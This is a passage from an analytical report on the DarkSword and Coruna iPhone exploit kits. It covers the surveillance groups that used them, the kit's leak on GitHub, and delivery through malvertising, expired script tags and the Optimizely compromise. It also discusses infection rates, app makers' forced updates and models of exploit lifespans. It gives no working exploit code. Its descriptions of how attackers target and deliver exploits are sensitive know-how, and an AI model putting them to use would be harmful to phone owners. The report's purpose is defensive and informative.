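| Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor | Turkey, November 2025; Malaysia, January 2026 | 18.4 to 18.7 | GHOSTSABER, a backdoor that copies files and can run further code |
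| UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Ukraine, December 2025 to March 2026 | 18.4 to 18.6 | GHOSTBLADE, which copies messages, passwords and wallet data but does not keep running |

The Saudi attacks used a website that imitated Snapchat. The page loaded the exploits in an invisible frame and then sent the visitor to the real Snapchat site. If the visitor was using Chrome, the page reopened itself in Safari, which suggests the group had no exploit chain for Chrome.

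PARS Defense was more careful, disguising its code and encrypting the exploits it sent to the phone, much as the attackers who used the Mongolian government websites had done. In Malaysia, the page also ran extra checks on the visitor's device before sending anything.

In Ukraine, the attackers again used watering holes. They broke into news and government websites, according to a Ukrainian government report described in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026). Unlike PARS Defense, the group did not add encryption, and its payload still contained the programmers' comments and debugging messages.

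### Evidence of a common source

The three sets of users deployed different payloads but used the same exploits and nearly the same *loader*, the script that checks a phone's iOS version and fetches a matching exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that all three had started with code from the same developers and adapted it.

Mistakes in the Saudi group's loader support this. The first version Google saw had a browser exploit only for phones running iOS versions earlier than 18.6. Several days later the group added an exploit for 18.6, but the new loader sent it to every phone, including those that needed the first exploit. The loader also didn't account for iOS 18.7, which had been out for two months. Google thought somebody might have written this update months before the group obtained or used it. When the group added support for 18.7 later in November, its loader sent the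 18.7 exploit to every phone.

Whoever wrote these exploits would have known which phones each one worked on, so the Saudi group was probably running code from someone else. PARS Defense and the Russian group used loaders that selected the right exploit for each phone. Google suggests that those two users may have fixed the errors themselves, or that the Saudi group may have received an early version that the developers later corrected.

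The Russian group also seems to have used code it didn't fully understand. The Saudi group's page left a marker in the visitor's browser and checked for it to avoid attacking the same person twice. The Russian group's page set the marker but never checked for it, and its code included a comment in Russian that the marker was being set in case it was still needed.

The Russian group's use of GHOSTBLADE makes it less likely that the group copied the chain from somebody else's attack, though copying would also fit these signs. Google thinks the DarkSword developers wrote GHOSTBLADE, because its style matches the exploits and it is closely integrated with their supporting code. Neither of the other users is known to have deployed it, so the Russian group could not have captured it from their known attacks. A sale by the developers or a reseller is a simpler explanation. The Russian group's copy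 lacked the support for iOS 18.7 that the other users' copies already had, perhaps because the group had bought an older version.

The code contains few clues about who developed it. One of GHOSTBLADE's libraries refers to a missing function called "startSandworm", and Sandworm is a common name for the Russian military hackers behind NotPetya. Google suspects the name is only a codename for another exploit here.

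### The copy on GitHub

TechCrunch first reported that DarkSword was on GitHub, and the news had spread widely by 24 March, six days after Google's report. 9to5Mac quoted TechCrunch as saying that "someone" had leaked a newer version of the kit. Tom's Guide reported in *'Darksword' exploit just went global* that whoever posted the kit appears to have captured the attack while it was in use.

The leak most likely came from the Russian group behind the attacks in Ukraine, which had done less than the other known users to hide its code. Censys later examined websites running the leaked kit and found Russian comments carried over from the leaked code. Like the Russian group's version, the kit included GHOSTBLADE, and its core files had browser exploits labelled for iOS 18.4 and 18.6 but none for 18.7. One page that Censys reproduced still fetched its loader from a server that Google had linked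 to the attacks in Ukraine.

The files included the developers' notes. According to AppleInsider, one note describes a tool that copies "forensically-relevant files" from iPhones, and another part of the code covers what happens after the exploits succeed.

DarkSword was much easier to reuse than most captured exploits because a programmer could read and edit every stage of it. The copy on GitHub also came with a finished payload, so a new user did not have to write one. Apostol (2026) warned in *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub* that even inexperienced hackers could use it.

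Such users still had to attract visitors and receive the stolen data. They also couldn't easily extend the kit to other versions of iOS, because the exploits depend on details of the phone's memory that change between versions. Apostol's warning that the leak threatened devices running "iOS 18 or older" was too broad, since DarkSword doesn't work on versions before 18.4.

Before the leak, Apple had responded to the reports on Coruna and DarkSword by publishing advice on updating. After the leak, its spokesperson Sarah O'Rourke told reporters that software updates protected users and that Lockdown Mode also worked against DarkSword. Censys still linked to the GitHub repository in its summer report, which suggests that GitHub had left it up, though the link may no longer have worked. Removing the repository would not have deleted the copies that people had already downloaded.

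### Who adopted it

By the summer, Censys estimated that "at least seven, and probably eight" unrelated operators had DarkSword. Censys did not list them all, so it isn't clear whether the total includes the users Google identified in March. If it does, the leak may have added only four or five operators.

On 30 July 2026 Censys counted 27 servers and 180 websites connected with the kit. These counts are weak evidence of how many groups were involved, because a single operator, probably Chinese-speaking, ran well over a hundred of the sites. Many of those sites imitated the sign-in page for Amazon's cloud service. The site count may also overstate the number of working attacks, since 49 of the 100 sites Censys tested in April served none of the kit's known core files. However, Censys's counts left out the newest servers, because its scanners took days to recognise them.

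The April test also showed that the operators had changed little of the code. The scripts for stealing passwords and iCloud data were identical on every site that had them. The loader existed in 14 versions, which Censys attributes mainly to the need to match different versions of iOS. Two combinations of files accounted for 63 of the 100 sites, as one would expect if one operator had set up the same kit many times.

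Some operators protected their servers badly. A server in Frankfurt had an *open directory*, a folder whose contents any visitor can list. It held the operator's command history and traces of a tool for finding hidden pages on websites. A server in Singapore had login pages for managing both DarkSword and Coruna. Censys had earlier documented a French-speaking operator who combined the two kits. In October, *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report* (Lake, 2026) described another Censys investigation involving both.

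Exposed servers help investigators, but operators replace them quickly. Seven servers had the same "DarkSword Admin" login page on 30 July, and five were not serving it a week earlier. The page hadn't changed, so Censys could find the new servers by searching for exact copies of it. A defender who only blocked known addresses would have missed most of the seven.

At least one group has improved DarkSword's payload. In August 2026, iVerify found a new payload, P7, on a bank employee's infected iPhone (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Gefahr für iPhones*). P7 uses no new flaws and is installed only after DarkSword has succeeded. *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* (Jungco, 2026) reports that P7 steals cryptocurrency wallet data and the contents of the keychain, where the iPhone stores passwords, and can take commands from a remote operator. GHOSTBLADE, the payload that came with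 the leaked kit, could not take commands. The criminal advertising operation that Roshan and Stein investigated also used kits from the DarkSword and Coruna families.

### Whether Google should have published

The copy appeared on GitHub so soon after Google's report that the report may have prompted it. The report listed servers used in each campaign and printed parts of the loader, and Google uploaded a sample of GHOSTBLADE to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files with security companies. The Ukrainian campaign was still active in March, so a reader who acted quickly might have been able to download the rest of the chain from the attackers' server.

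Nobody has shown that the poster did this. The poster may have captured the chain earlier and posted it only once it was in the news. But many more people learned from the report that there was something worth capturing.

In Google's defence, it published only after Apple had fixed all six flaws. It first saw DarkSword in early November 2025 and reported the flaws to Apple later that year. An iPhone with the latest software was therefore safe from the copy on GitHub, whereas Flash users had no fix when Phineas Fisher released Hacking Team's files. Google's delay also meant that the attacks in Ukraine continued for months without a public warning, although Google worked with Ukraine's computer emergency team to limit them.

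Publication also made DarkSword easier to detect. Google released rules that help security software recognise the three payloads, and added the attackers' sites to Safe Browsing, a list that browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages. These measures work best against people who reuse the leaked files unchanged, because a surveillance vendor can read Google's report and rewrite its code.

Keeping quiet might not have contained DarkSword. Coruna had reached thieves before Google published anything about it. DarkSword already had at least three sets of users, and one of them was sending it, with little protection against copying, to visitors of Ukrainian websites.

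The leak was most likely to harm people who had not updated their iPhones. Before it, the known attackers were mostly interested in particular countries or people. Afterwards, thieves could target anyone with an old version of iOS 18. Rocky Cole of iVerify, which had helped publish the research, called the leak "extremely alarming" and told CyberScoop he assumed people were using the kit worldwide.

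On balance, Google was right to warn the public, because fixes were available and the chain was already spreading. The case for publishing every detail at once is weaker. iPhone owners needed to know which versions were vulnerable and how to update, but had little use for the addresses of the attackers' servers. Google could have shared those only with security teams until the servers were offline. That would have made the chain harder to capture, but organisations outside that group would have had to wait for information they could use to block the attacks.

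## How the leaked kits reach ordinary phones

By the autumn of 2026, thieves no longer needed to buy an exploit to rob iPhone owners. DarkSword had been on GitHub since March, and criminals had been using Coruna since at least the end of 2025. Thieves still had to get people with vulnerable phones to load a page containing one of the kits. Several groups did this by buying web traffic, much as ordinary advertisers and scammers do.

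### Why thieves want volume

A thief has little reason to choose victims carefully. In *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026), Rocky Cole of iVerify says that an executive's passwords are not necessarily worth more than an average employee's to criminals who resell them.

Most visitors to an infected website are no use to a thief who wants cryptocurrency. Coruna works on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 and DarkSword on 18.4 to 18.7, so neither works on the versions in between or on iOS 26. Many people with a vulnerable phone also own no cryptocurrency. If one visitor in 100 has a vulnerable phone, and one in 20 of those has a wallet worth emptying, the thief needs 2,000 visitors on average for each theft. A spy who wants one official's messages gains nothing from attacking anyone else, and each extra attack makes discovery more likely.

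This contrast is weaker when spies use exploits for flaws that Apple has already fixed, because those exploits are less worth protecting. In October 2026 the French security company Sekoia discovered a campaign that it attributes to APT29, the Russian group behind the attacks through Mongolian government websites. According to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026), the group used DarkSword on iPhones. It altered several websites, including those of an American chemical industry association and a Bulgarian military publication or organisation. For a week it also controlled a script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that measures web traffic. Sekoia could not tell whether the group was targeting visitors to particular sites or collecting data from every unpatched phone to sort through later.

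### Advertisements aimed at vulnerable phones

A watering hole attacks whoever visits, including many people whose phones the exploit doesn't work on. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) explains how advertising reduces this waste. Advertising platforms let buyers choose an audience by device, operating system version, location and interests. An attacker with an exploit for iOS 18.5 can therefore pay to reach only iPhones running that version, and only users interested in cryptocurrency.

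Some advertisements link to a page that contains the exploit kit, so the victim has to tap them. Others carry code that starts the attack as soon as the advertisement loads. Parker calls this a "half-click" attack, because the victim only has to open an app or page that shows advertisements.

Surveillance vendors used the method before criminals did. Parker cites Citizen Lab research on Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company. When one of its ads appeared, the company's server checked the device's network address and advertising identifiers, then sent further code to chosen targets and an empty response to everyone else. Citizen Lab found at least 45 targeted devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera and linked the attacks with high confidence to the surveillance vendor Candiru. Between March and June 2026, one ad-buying platform involved appeared to win about 442 million of the 3.8 billion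 bids it placed for advertising slots. If the server sent code only to its targets, almost none of those slots led to an attack.

Criminals can use the same system without a list of targets. iVerify recorded two DarkSword attacks on one person who had no obvious value to a spy. The first came through an advertisement while the person was browsing Instagram, and needed no tap. The second came from a different attacker, who used a different variant of the kit, after the person clicked a link. iVerify believes both attackers wanted cryptocurrency. A single case can't show how common such attacks are, but two unconnected groups are more likely to hit the same person if each is attacking many people.

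### MoldyRoost

The largest advertising operation described so far is MoldyRoost, which Roshan and Stein investigated for Confiant, a company that looks for malicious advertisements. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, they linked more than 480 advertising domains to it, in six clusters that mostly used their own code. The advertisements targeted people in over 47 countries. The largest cluster aimed more advertising domains at Japan than at anywhere except Hong Kong, according to TECH+'s *iPhone、広告を1回タップするだけでマルウェアに感染の恐れ 日本が主要な標的に* (2026).

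The operators buy advertising space through automated systems that place ads on many websites at once. Tapping an ad opens a landing page, which the operators hide from investigators by *cloaking*, or showing different visitors different content. If a visitor is suitable, a script called a router reads the phone's iOS version and picks a matching exploit kit.

In mid-November one of the operation's servers left its source code exposed. The router in that code assigned every version from iOS 13.0 to iOS 26 to one of four kits, named Coruna, SilkPath, DarkSword and GhostWave. Together the kits would cover nearly every iPhone in use, but the evidence for the two new ones, SilkPath and GhostWave, is incomplete. According to a comment in the code, SilkPath "fills post-Coruna gap", but its files were missing. GhostWave is for phones already patched against DarkSword, and its file for iOS 26.3 was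 missing too. The code shows that the operators planned to attack newer phones, but not that they had exploits that worked on them.

The same code shows how the operators tracked where their victims came from. It builds a separate payload for each "channel", their term for a campaign that brings in victims. When a payload steals a wallet, the operators' server can identify the victim's channel and credits the theft to it. Legitimate advertisers track sales in a similar way to learn which advertisements are worth paying for. The operators could use the records to drop advertisements that cost more than they yielded, or to share the proceeds with whoever supplied the visitors. Either use makes sense only for a business that expects many thefts.

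### Expired domains that websites still load

Most websites load code from other companies, for instance to count visitors or show advertisements. The site's owner adds a line called a *tag*, which tells the visitor's browser to fetch a script from the other company's domain. If that company closes, the tag often stays on the page because nothing visibly breaks. Eventually the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner can then run code on every site that still has the tag, without breaking into any of them.

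*DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) describes an operation that did this with more than 660 domains. Scott Helme, who works for Report URI, a company that monitors the scripts websites load, investigated the operation with iVerify. They found the old tags on thousands of websites, which they estimated receive 135 million visits a month. There were far fewer attacks than visits, because the total includes visits from computers, Android phones and updated iPhones, and the script did nothing to almost all visitors.

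When the script selected a visitor, the operator's server redirected the browser to a page chosen for that person. Helme thinks the operator was selling visitors to the highest bidder. Some visitors went to fake prize pages, betting sites or advertisements for dentists. The group using the iPhone kits was another of the operator's customers, so it didn't have to find the expired domains or manage the tags. It didn't have to write the exploits either.

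Parker describes a smaller example, also from Helme's research. Someone re-registered ecomtrack, an expired analytics domain, on 15 September 2026, and online shops that still had its tag began loading the new owner's code. Traffic brokers sold the shoppers' traffic to an investment scam, an online casino and a fake cryptocurrency trading site. The trading site served DarkSword to people using Safari on a vulnerable version of iOS.

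These operators took more care to avoid investigators than the thieves who first used Coruna, who had attacked the same test phones repeatedly. DeadTag's server stopped responding to Helme's team when they connected from a data centre or came back too often, so the team had to use home internet connections and keep changing them. The exploits were no longer secret by then, so the operators were probably protecting their domains and their supply of visitors, which they would lose if website owners found and removed the old tags.

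### Fake finance sites and casinos

Attackers need a page to send visitors to when they arrive through an advertisement or an old tag. The thieves in China who used Coruna built fake finance sites, and the group that bought visitors from DeadTag used an imitation of Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. That page served whichever of the two kits suited the visitor's iPhone. Visitors to finance and betting sites are more likely than most people to own cryptocurrency, which makes imitations of these sites useful to thieves who want to steal it.

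Criminals can also put a kit on many such sites at once. ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026) reports research by a group called Ohey on a network of sites promoting one casino. From 10 November, each site contained an invisible frame that sent vulnerable iPhones to one of the two kits. The sites also reported back whether the exploit had worked and checked whether it had crashed the browser. The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of victims, because the sites appear to share a template, and one change to it could have added the frame to all of them.

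Other attackers use current news to lure victims. *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a page that pretended to take orders for a new iPhone. People with old phones are likely to want a new one, so the page probably attracted visitors whose phones were vulnerable.

### The Optimizely attack of 16 November

People who avoid advertisements and unfamiliar sites can still encounter these kits on websites they trust. Optimizely makes software that websites use to test different versions of a page on their visitors. Each customer's site loads a script from Optimizely, which includes a field for the customer's own code. On 16 November 2026, an attacker inserted malicious code into that field for many customers at once.

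Helme's *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* (2026) reports 188 altered scripts belonging to 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN, Zoom and HSBC. Helme checked 1,611 Optimizely scripts, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). The real number is probably higher, because Report URI could check only the scripts it found in time.

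The earliest alteration Helme saw was in the BBC's script at 04:21 UTC, and a capture two hours earlier was clean. Zoom's script changed at 11:20. A mass clean-up began at about 20:40. The code was still in 169 scripts at 20:56, but in only one by 21:52. The attack lasted about seventeen and a half hours from the first alteration seen, but much less on some sites. Optimizely's central control over its customers' scripts explains how one attacker could reach so many sites and how the code disappeared from nearly all of them within about an hour.

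The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the page with the attacker's own to divert payments, and it stole payment card details, cookies and screenshots. On iPhones and iPads, it was set up to load Coruna and DarkSword. The attacker rebuilt the payload 26 times during the day (Krebs, 2026, *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites*), so visitors at different hours may have faced different attacks.

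Optimizely said the attacker had exploited a vulnerability in its product and that it had fixed the flaw, but its incident notice did not explain how the flaw worked. Helme traced the same attacker's code to Turkish websites in September and, from 13 November, to scripts that websites load from three other suppliers.

Website owners could partly protect visitors with a *content security policy*, a list of the domains the browser should allow to supply code or receive data. Most of the altered Optimizely scripts fetched the payload from a domain the attacker had registered that morning, and a strict policy would have blocked that domain. Krebs reports that 68 of the affected sites had no policy, and 50 had one loose enough to allow both the payload and the data theft. Only 24 had a policy that blocked the payload completely. Strict policies are inconvenient for marketing departments, which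 like to add new services quickly. They also wouldn't stop DeadTag on a site that still listed the expired domain as trusted.

Report URI, which monitors websites, confirmed no case in which the attack took over an iPhone, but Helme told The Record that the company had no way of seeing how many iOS devices the attacker infected (Greig, 2026, *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites*). The evidence indicates that the altered scripts offered the kits to visitors of very popular sites for part of a day. Someone would have to examine the phones to learn how often the exploits worked.

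Roshan and Stein consider the Optimizely attack separate from MoldyRoost. But the attack's router, the code that directs visitors to the exploits, is from the same family as the routers in two MoldyRoost clusters, so criminals may be sharing or selling routers as well as exploits.

### What iVerify's infection rates can show

iVerify does examine phones. In a report published on 10 November 2026, it gave a rate of 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer scans and 0.7 per 1,000 scans in companies. About 75% of its detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the other 25% involved commercial spyware such as NSO Group's Pegasus, according to Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*.

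The consumer figure comes from people who chose to use iVerify's free check. Some presumably did so because their phone was behaving oddly or they had read about an attack, which would push the figure above the rate for iPhone owners in general. Others may be unusually careful and install every update, which would push it below. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger. Cole said iVerify had scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices but declined to give the exact number.

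In December 2024 iVerify reported 2.5 Pegasus infections per 1,000 devices scanned. If a quarter of the 2026 consumer detections were commercial spyware, the comparable rate would now be about 0.27 per 1,000, almost 90% lower. The drop may mostly reflect who is being scanned. Two years ago many of the people who asked for a check were prominent and had reason to suspect spyware, and the number of consumers using iVerify has since quadrupled.

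Cole argues that the wider audience makes the 2026 rate more worrying. iVerify had expected the infection rate to fall as more ordinary people used the check, but Starks reports that it held roughly steady. This is reasonable evidence that criminals are now reaching people whom spies would have ignored, but weaker evidence of how much the danger has grown, because news about the kits may have prompted people with infected phones to seek a check.

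The scans can also miss infections. iVerify says attackers erased their traces before defenders could respond, and some payloads stop running once they have copied the targeted data. iVerify attributes the lower rate in companies to enforced updates and other security controls. That is plausible, but the rates may also differ because companies scan their employees' phones, while consumers seek out a scan themselves.

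For these reasons, the rate is not a sound estimate for all iPhones. Multiplying it by a billion phones would give more than a million infections, a number no evidence supports. iVerify has a commercial interest in large numbers, which is a reason to want the number of phones scanned and an independent check of the results before relying on the exact rate. That interest is not enough to dismiss its detections, which fit what Confiant and Report URI found on the web.

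### Money lost

The best-documented loss is small. According to Krebs, Report URI estimated that the Optimizely attacker stole about $7,500 in cryptocurrency, along with an unknown number of card records. Researchers could trace the money because the code contained the attacker's cryptocurrency addresses, and cryptocurrency payments are usually public. The low total is not very surprising, since few people who open a news site are about to send a cryptocurrency payment from it.

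Thefts through Coruna and DarkSword are harder to add up, and there is no reliable public total for either kit. A thief who copies a wallet's recovery words can send its contents to any address, and outsiders can't easily tell that transfer from one the owner made. Smalley writes that criminals stole cryptocurrency from all of the 42,000 or more devices in iVerify's estimate for Coruna, but iVerify had said only that the attack affected them, and some probably had no wallet.

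### Warnings and forced updates

Apple has responded mainly by fixing the flaws. It also sends threat notifications to people it believes are targets of commercial spyware. In August 2026, it sent a new round to users in 110 countries, according to iClarified's *Apple Sends Spyware Threat Alerts to Users in 110 Countries* (2026).

Those notifications don't seem to reach victims of the leaked kits. iVerify found no phone infected with Coruna or DarkSword whose owner had received one, and suggested that Apple might be focusing too much on governments and well-known spyware companies. Apple may reasonably prefer to tell all users to update, since the fixes protect everyone. But updating doesn't make stolen passwords safe again, so owners of infected phones need to know to change them.

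App makers began issuing their own warnings in November. Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency app targeted by the spyware Helme analysed, warned early in the month that Coruna and DarkSword could expose wallet data. On 27 November the messaging service Telegram began showing an alert to people with outdated versions of iOS. Its founder, Pavel Durov, wrote that "iPhone users are being hacked on a massive scale". VPNLab's *Telegram warns old iOS iPhones can be hacked via websites* (2026) points out that he gave no number of victims and named no exploit or attacker. His statement therefore adds little to the evidence about how many people the kits have harmed.

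WhatsApp went further on 30 November. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports that WhatsApp will log people out when it detects signs of an attack, and make them update iOS before they can sign back in. Over the following weeks it will require everyone on a vulnerable version to update, even without signs of an attack. New accounts will also need a secure version. *WhatsApp starts logging out iPhone users on older iOS versions* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the log-outs had begun by 2 December. WhatsApp and Telegram did not name the kits, but they described phones being infected just by opening a website, which fits Coruna and DarkSword.

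The requirement is likely to get more phones updated than another alert would, because people can ignore a warning for months but few who rely on WhatsApp will accept losing it. It will be hardest on people whose phones are too old to run a secure version of iOS, who may have to buy a new phone or stop using the app. Logging someone out also doesn't remove spyware from the phone or protect the wallets and passwords in other apps.

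## How long a leaked exploit stays useful

An exploit stays *exclusive* until someone other than its holder finds the flaw or gets the code, and it stays *effective* as long as people use devices on which it works. These two periods can end years apart. WannaCry hit computers 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used, and criminals were still using Coruna in November 2026, although Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws it exploits in January 2024. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to estimate how long the exploit will stay exclusive, but after a leak, the danger to the public depends mostly on how long it stays effective.

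### How long a flaw stays secret

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimates that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average. Ablon and Bogart obtained data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of researchers that they call BUSBY. More than half of the exploits were still publicly unknown in March 2016.

A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months after someone in the group found the flaw, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart checked whether the type of flaw, the platform, the availability of the source code or the class of exploit predicted a long life. None clearly did, though their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. This is a problem for the "nobody but us" doctrine, which requires an agency to judge in advance which flaws others won't find.

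Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. That is close to the experience of Brown, an exploit seller at the company Exodus, who disputed the RAND estimate in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. He put the average nearer one year and the maximum at three. At least one person outside the buyer's control already knows about a bought flaw, and may sell it again or use it carelessly. The 6.9-year average therefore probably overstates how long exploits last for governments that buy them.

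A flaw can also disappear from new software without anyone discovering it, when programmers rewrite the code around it for another reason. The exploit then works only on older versions, but the flaw is still secret. Some of the flaws used by Coruna may have disappeared this way. Google could match only 12 of the 23 exploits to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, though it called its matching provisional.

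### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In Ablon and Bogart's data, outsiders found and disclosed a median of 5.7% of a collection's vulnerabilities within a year, though the share varied a lot between years. It was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It examined over 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how often two parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

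Those figures come from the corrected version of October 2017. In the July version, Herr and colleagues had relied on Chrome's own duplicate labels, some of which marked repeat reports by one person or by Google's automatic testing system. They had also estimated that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed the section on intelligence agencies' flaws from the revised paper, so that estimate deserves little weight.

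The two teams got different rates mainly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues compared flaws that different people reported to the same software makers. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection of flaws with those that became public, and they suggest that private researchers look for different flaws and use different methods. For instance, automatic testing often finds different flaws than a person does by hand. The 12.7% is also not an annual rate. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and few people have reason to report a flaw again once the maker has fixed it.

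For an agency with a secret collection, the 5.7% figure is the closer comparison, but it is probably too low because a flaw that two groups both keep secret counts as undiscovered. Buckeye used one of the NSA's Windows flaws in attacks for almost a year before Microsoft fixed it, and a count based on public disclosures would have missed this until somebody exposed the attacks.

The RAND numbers are also hard to reconcile. If exploits lost their secrecy only through rediscovery at a steady 5.7% a year, they would last about 17 years on average, which is longer than the average RAND reported. Part of the difference may come from researchers disclosing flaws they had found themselves, and part from using a median to summarize a rate that varied so much.

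### The odds for a whole collection

A low annual rate for one flaw becomes a high one for a large collection. Suppose an agency holds 23 secret flaws, one for each exploit in Coruna, and outsiders have a 5.7% chance of finding each one within a year. If the finds are independent, the chance that all 23 stay secret is 0.943^23, or about 26%. The chance that outsiders find at least one is

1 − 0.943^23 ≈ 74%.

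Discoveries are not really independent, because someone who finds a flaw in a browser is likely to search the nearby code and may find another. This clustering makes the chance of losing at least one flaw somewhat lower than 74%, but it also means an agency may lose several at once. In the extreme case, a theft can expose the whole collection in a day.

Losing one flaw out of 23 may not matter much to the holder, but an exploit chain can stop working when any one of its flaws is lost. At the same rate, a chain that depends on five secret flaws has about a 25% chance of losing at least one within a year.

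These rates come from a period when people did most of the searching. AI models can now examine far more code than human researchers could, which should raise the rates. Overlap may also grow, because public and private researchers used to work differently, but searchers who use the same few models are likely to notice the same flaws. Even before these models, outsiders were finding flaws from after 2008 faster than older ones. The size of the increase is uncertain, so the table shows the effect of doubling or quadrupling the RAND rate.

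| Chance that outsiders find a given flaw within a year | One flaw stays secret for three years | All five flaws in a chain stay secret for one year | Outsiders find at least one of 23 flaws within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 84% | 75% | 74% |
| 11.4% (doubled) | 70% | 55% | 94% |
| 22.8% (quadrupled) | 46% | 27% | 99.7% |

AI also makes a lost exploit easier to replace. In the RAND data, turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Claude Mythos Preview took about twelve hours to write its eight Firefox exploits, although it had the fixes to work from. Secret exploits are therefore likely to stay exclusive for less time, while more people become able to make new ones.

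### How many devices remain vulnerable

Once a fix is out, the number of vulnerable devices falls as people install it or replace the device. A simple model uses a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive decay:

N(t) = N₀ · (1/2)^(t/h)

Here N₀ is the number of vulnerable devices when the fix comes out, t is the time since then, and h is the time it takes half of the remaining vulnerable devices to update.

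If 100 million phones were vulnerable when a fix came out, and that number halved every two months, about 1.6 million would still be vulnerable after a year and fewer than 800 after 34 months.

Coruna shows that a half-life this short can't hold for everyone. The MoldyRoost advertisers were still using the kit in mid-November 2026, almost 34 months after Apple fixed the newest browser flaw it exploits. Buying ads around the world would not be worthwhile if they could reach only 800 phones. The kit also attacks versions of iOS much older than that fix, and its oldest kernel exploits use flaws catalogued in 2020.

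The model works better if it separates people who update promptly from people who don't. Suppose 90 million of the 100 million phones have a half-life of two months and the other 10 million have one of two years.

| Months after the fix | Vulnerable phones if all have a two-month half-life | Vulnerable phones if 10 million have a two-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 54 million |
| 6 | 12.5 million | 19.7 million |
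| 12 | 1.6 million | 8.5 million |
| 34 | About 760 | 3.7 million |

After two months the totals are almost the same, so a quick early fall in the number of vulnerable phones is a poor guide to how many will remain years later. In this model, a group's total time at risk is proportional to its size multiplied by its half-life, so the slow tenth of owners accounts for 57% of the time phones spend vulnerable. WhatsApp's forced updates could therefore reduce the danger considerably if they reach this group.

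Real half-lives are harder to establish. iVerify (2026) estimated in March that up to 270 million devices were still running iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2, the versions that DarkSword attacked in Ukraine. Many owners have since updated, but calculating a half-life would require a second count by the same method. If 67.5 million of those devices were still on those versions eight months later, the half-life would be four months, and if 170 million were, about a year.

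### Who does not update

Some people postpone updates, turn off automatic installation or have no storage left. Others don't want the new operating system version that includes the fix. *DarkSword* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Apple dealt with this second group. On 1 April 2026, two weeks after Google's report on DarkSword, Apple made iOS 18.7.7 available to every iPhone that supports iOS 18, so owners could get the fix without moving to iOS 26. Gupta calls this a rare step for Apple. It should shorten the half-life among people who dislike new versions but don't object to security updates.

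However, installing every update for an old version of iOS may not be enough. Google's report documents a Coruna infection of an iPhone XR running iOS 15.8.5, a late security update for iOS 15. One of the kit's browser exploits covers versions 15.6 to 16.1.2, and Google listed iOS 16.2 as the version that fixed it. An iPhone XR can run newer versions of iOS, but some older models can't.

Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that its maker no longer updates. The number of devices with such a flaw falls only as owners stop using them. People who can't afford a new phone are likely to keep an old one longest, so they may be exposed to leaked exploits for years after richer users are safe.

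### What a fix leaves in place

Fixing one flaw can break an exploit chain while leaving its other exploits usable. iOS 17.3 closed Coruna's last way into the browser, but one of the kit's exploits for bypassing Apple's memory protections still worked on iOS 17.4. Someone with new browser and kernel exploits could have combined them with that bypass until Apple fixed the flaw behind it in iOS 17.5. Google did not identify a fix for any of the kit's five pointer authentication bypasses. One of them worked on versions up to iOS 16.7.12, although Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw for iOS 16 users in 16.7.5.

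Apple also fixed DarkSword's flaws in stages, according to *Apple Active Exploit Chain DarkSword* (2026), an alert from WASOC, Western Australia's government security centre. For iPhones on iOS 18, version 18.7.2 fixed two of the flaws and 18.7.3 fixed another two. The alert lists one more flaw as fixed only in iOS 26.3. A phone on 18.7.2 was safe from the original chain but still had three of the flaws the chain used.

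Parts of a kit that don't depend on a single flaw can stay useful longer. iPhones normally prevent a program from writing new code into memory and then running it. Coruna has a module with several ways around this rule, and its kernel exploits contain other modules for getting past kernel defences. A programmer who finds a new flaw can reuse this work. Apple can stop a technique by strengthening the defence it bypasses, but that usually takes more work than fixing a single bug.

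An iPhone update also doesn't affect the criminals' advertising accounts, expired domains or fake finance sites. The criminals can keep sending visitors to the old exploits. When they get a new exploit, they can add it without building another delivery system.

They can also improve the payload, as with P7, the newer DarkSword payload. iVerify published its findings on P7 on 8 October 2026 (Mendes, *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones*, 2026). An operator can use P7 to steal files, photos and notes remotely, in addition to wallet data and passwords (IBTimes UK, *Unpatched iPhones Are Being Targeted by P7 DarkSword Spyware*, 2026).

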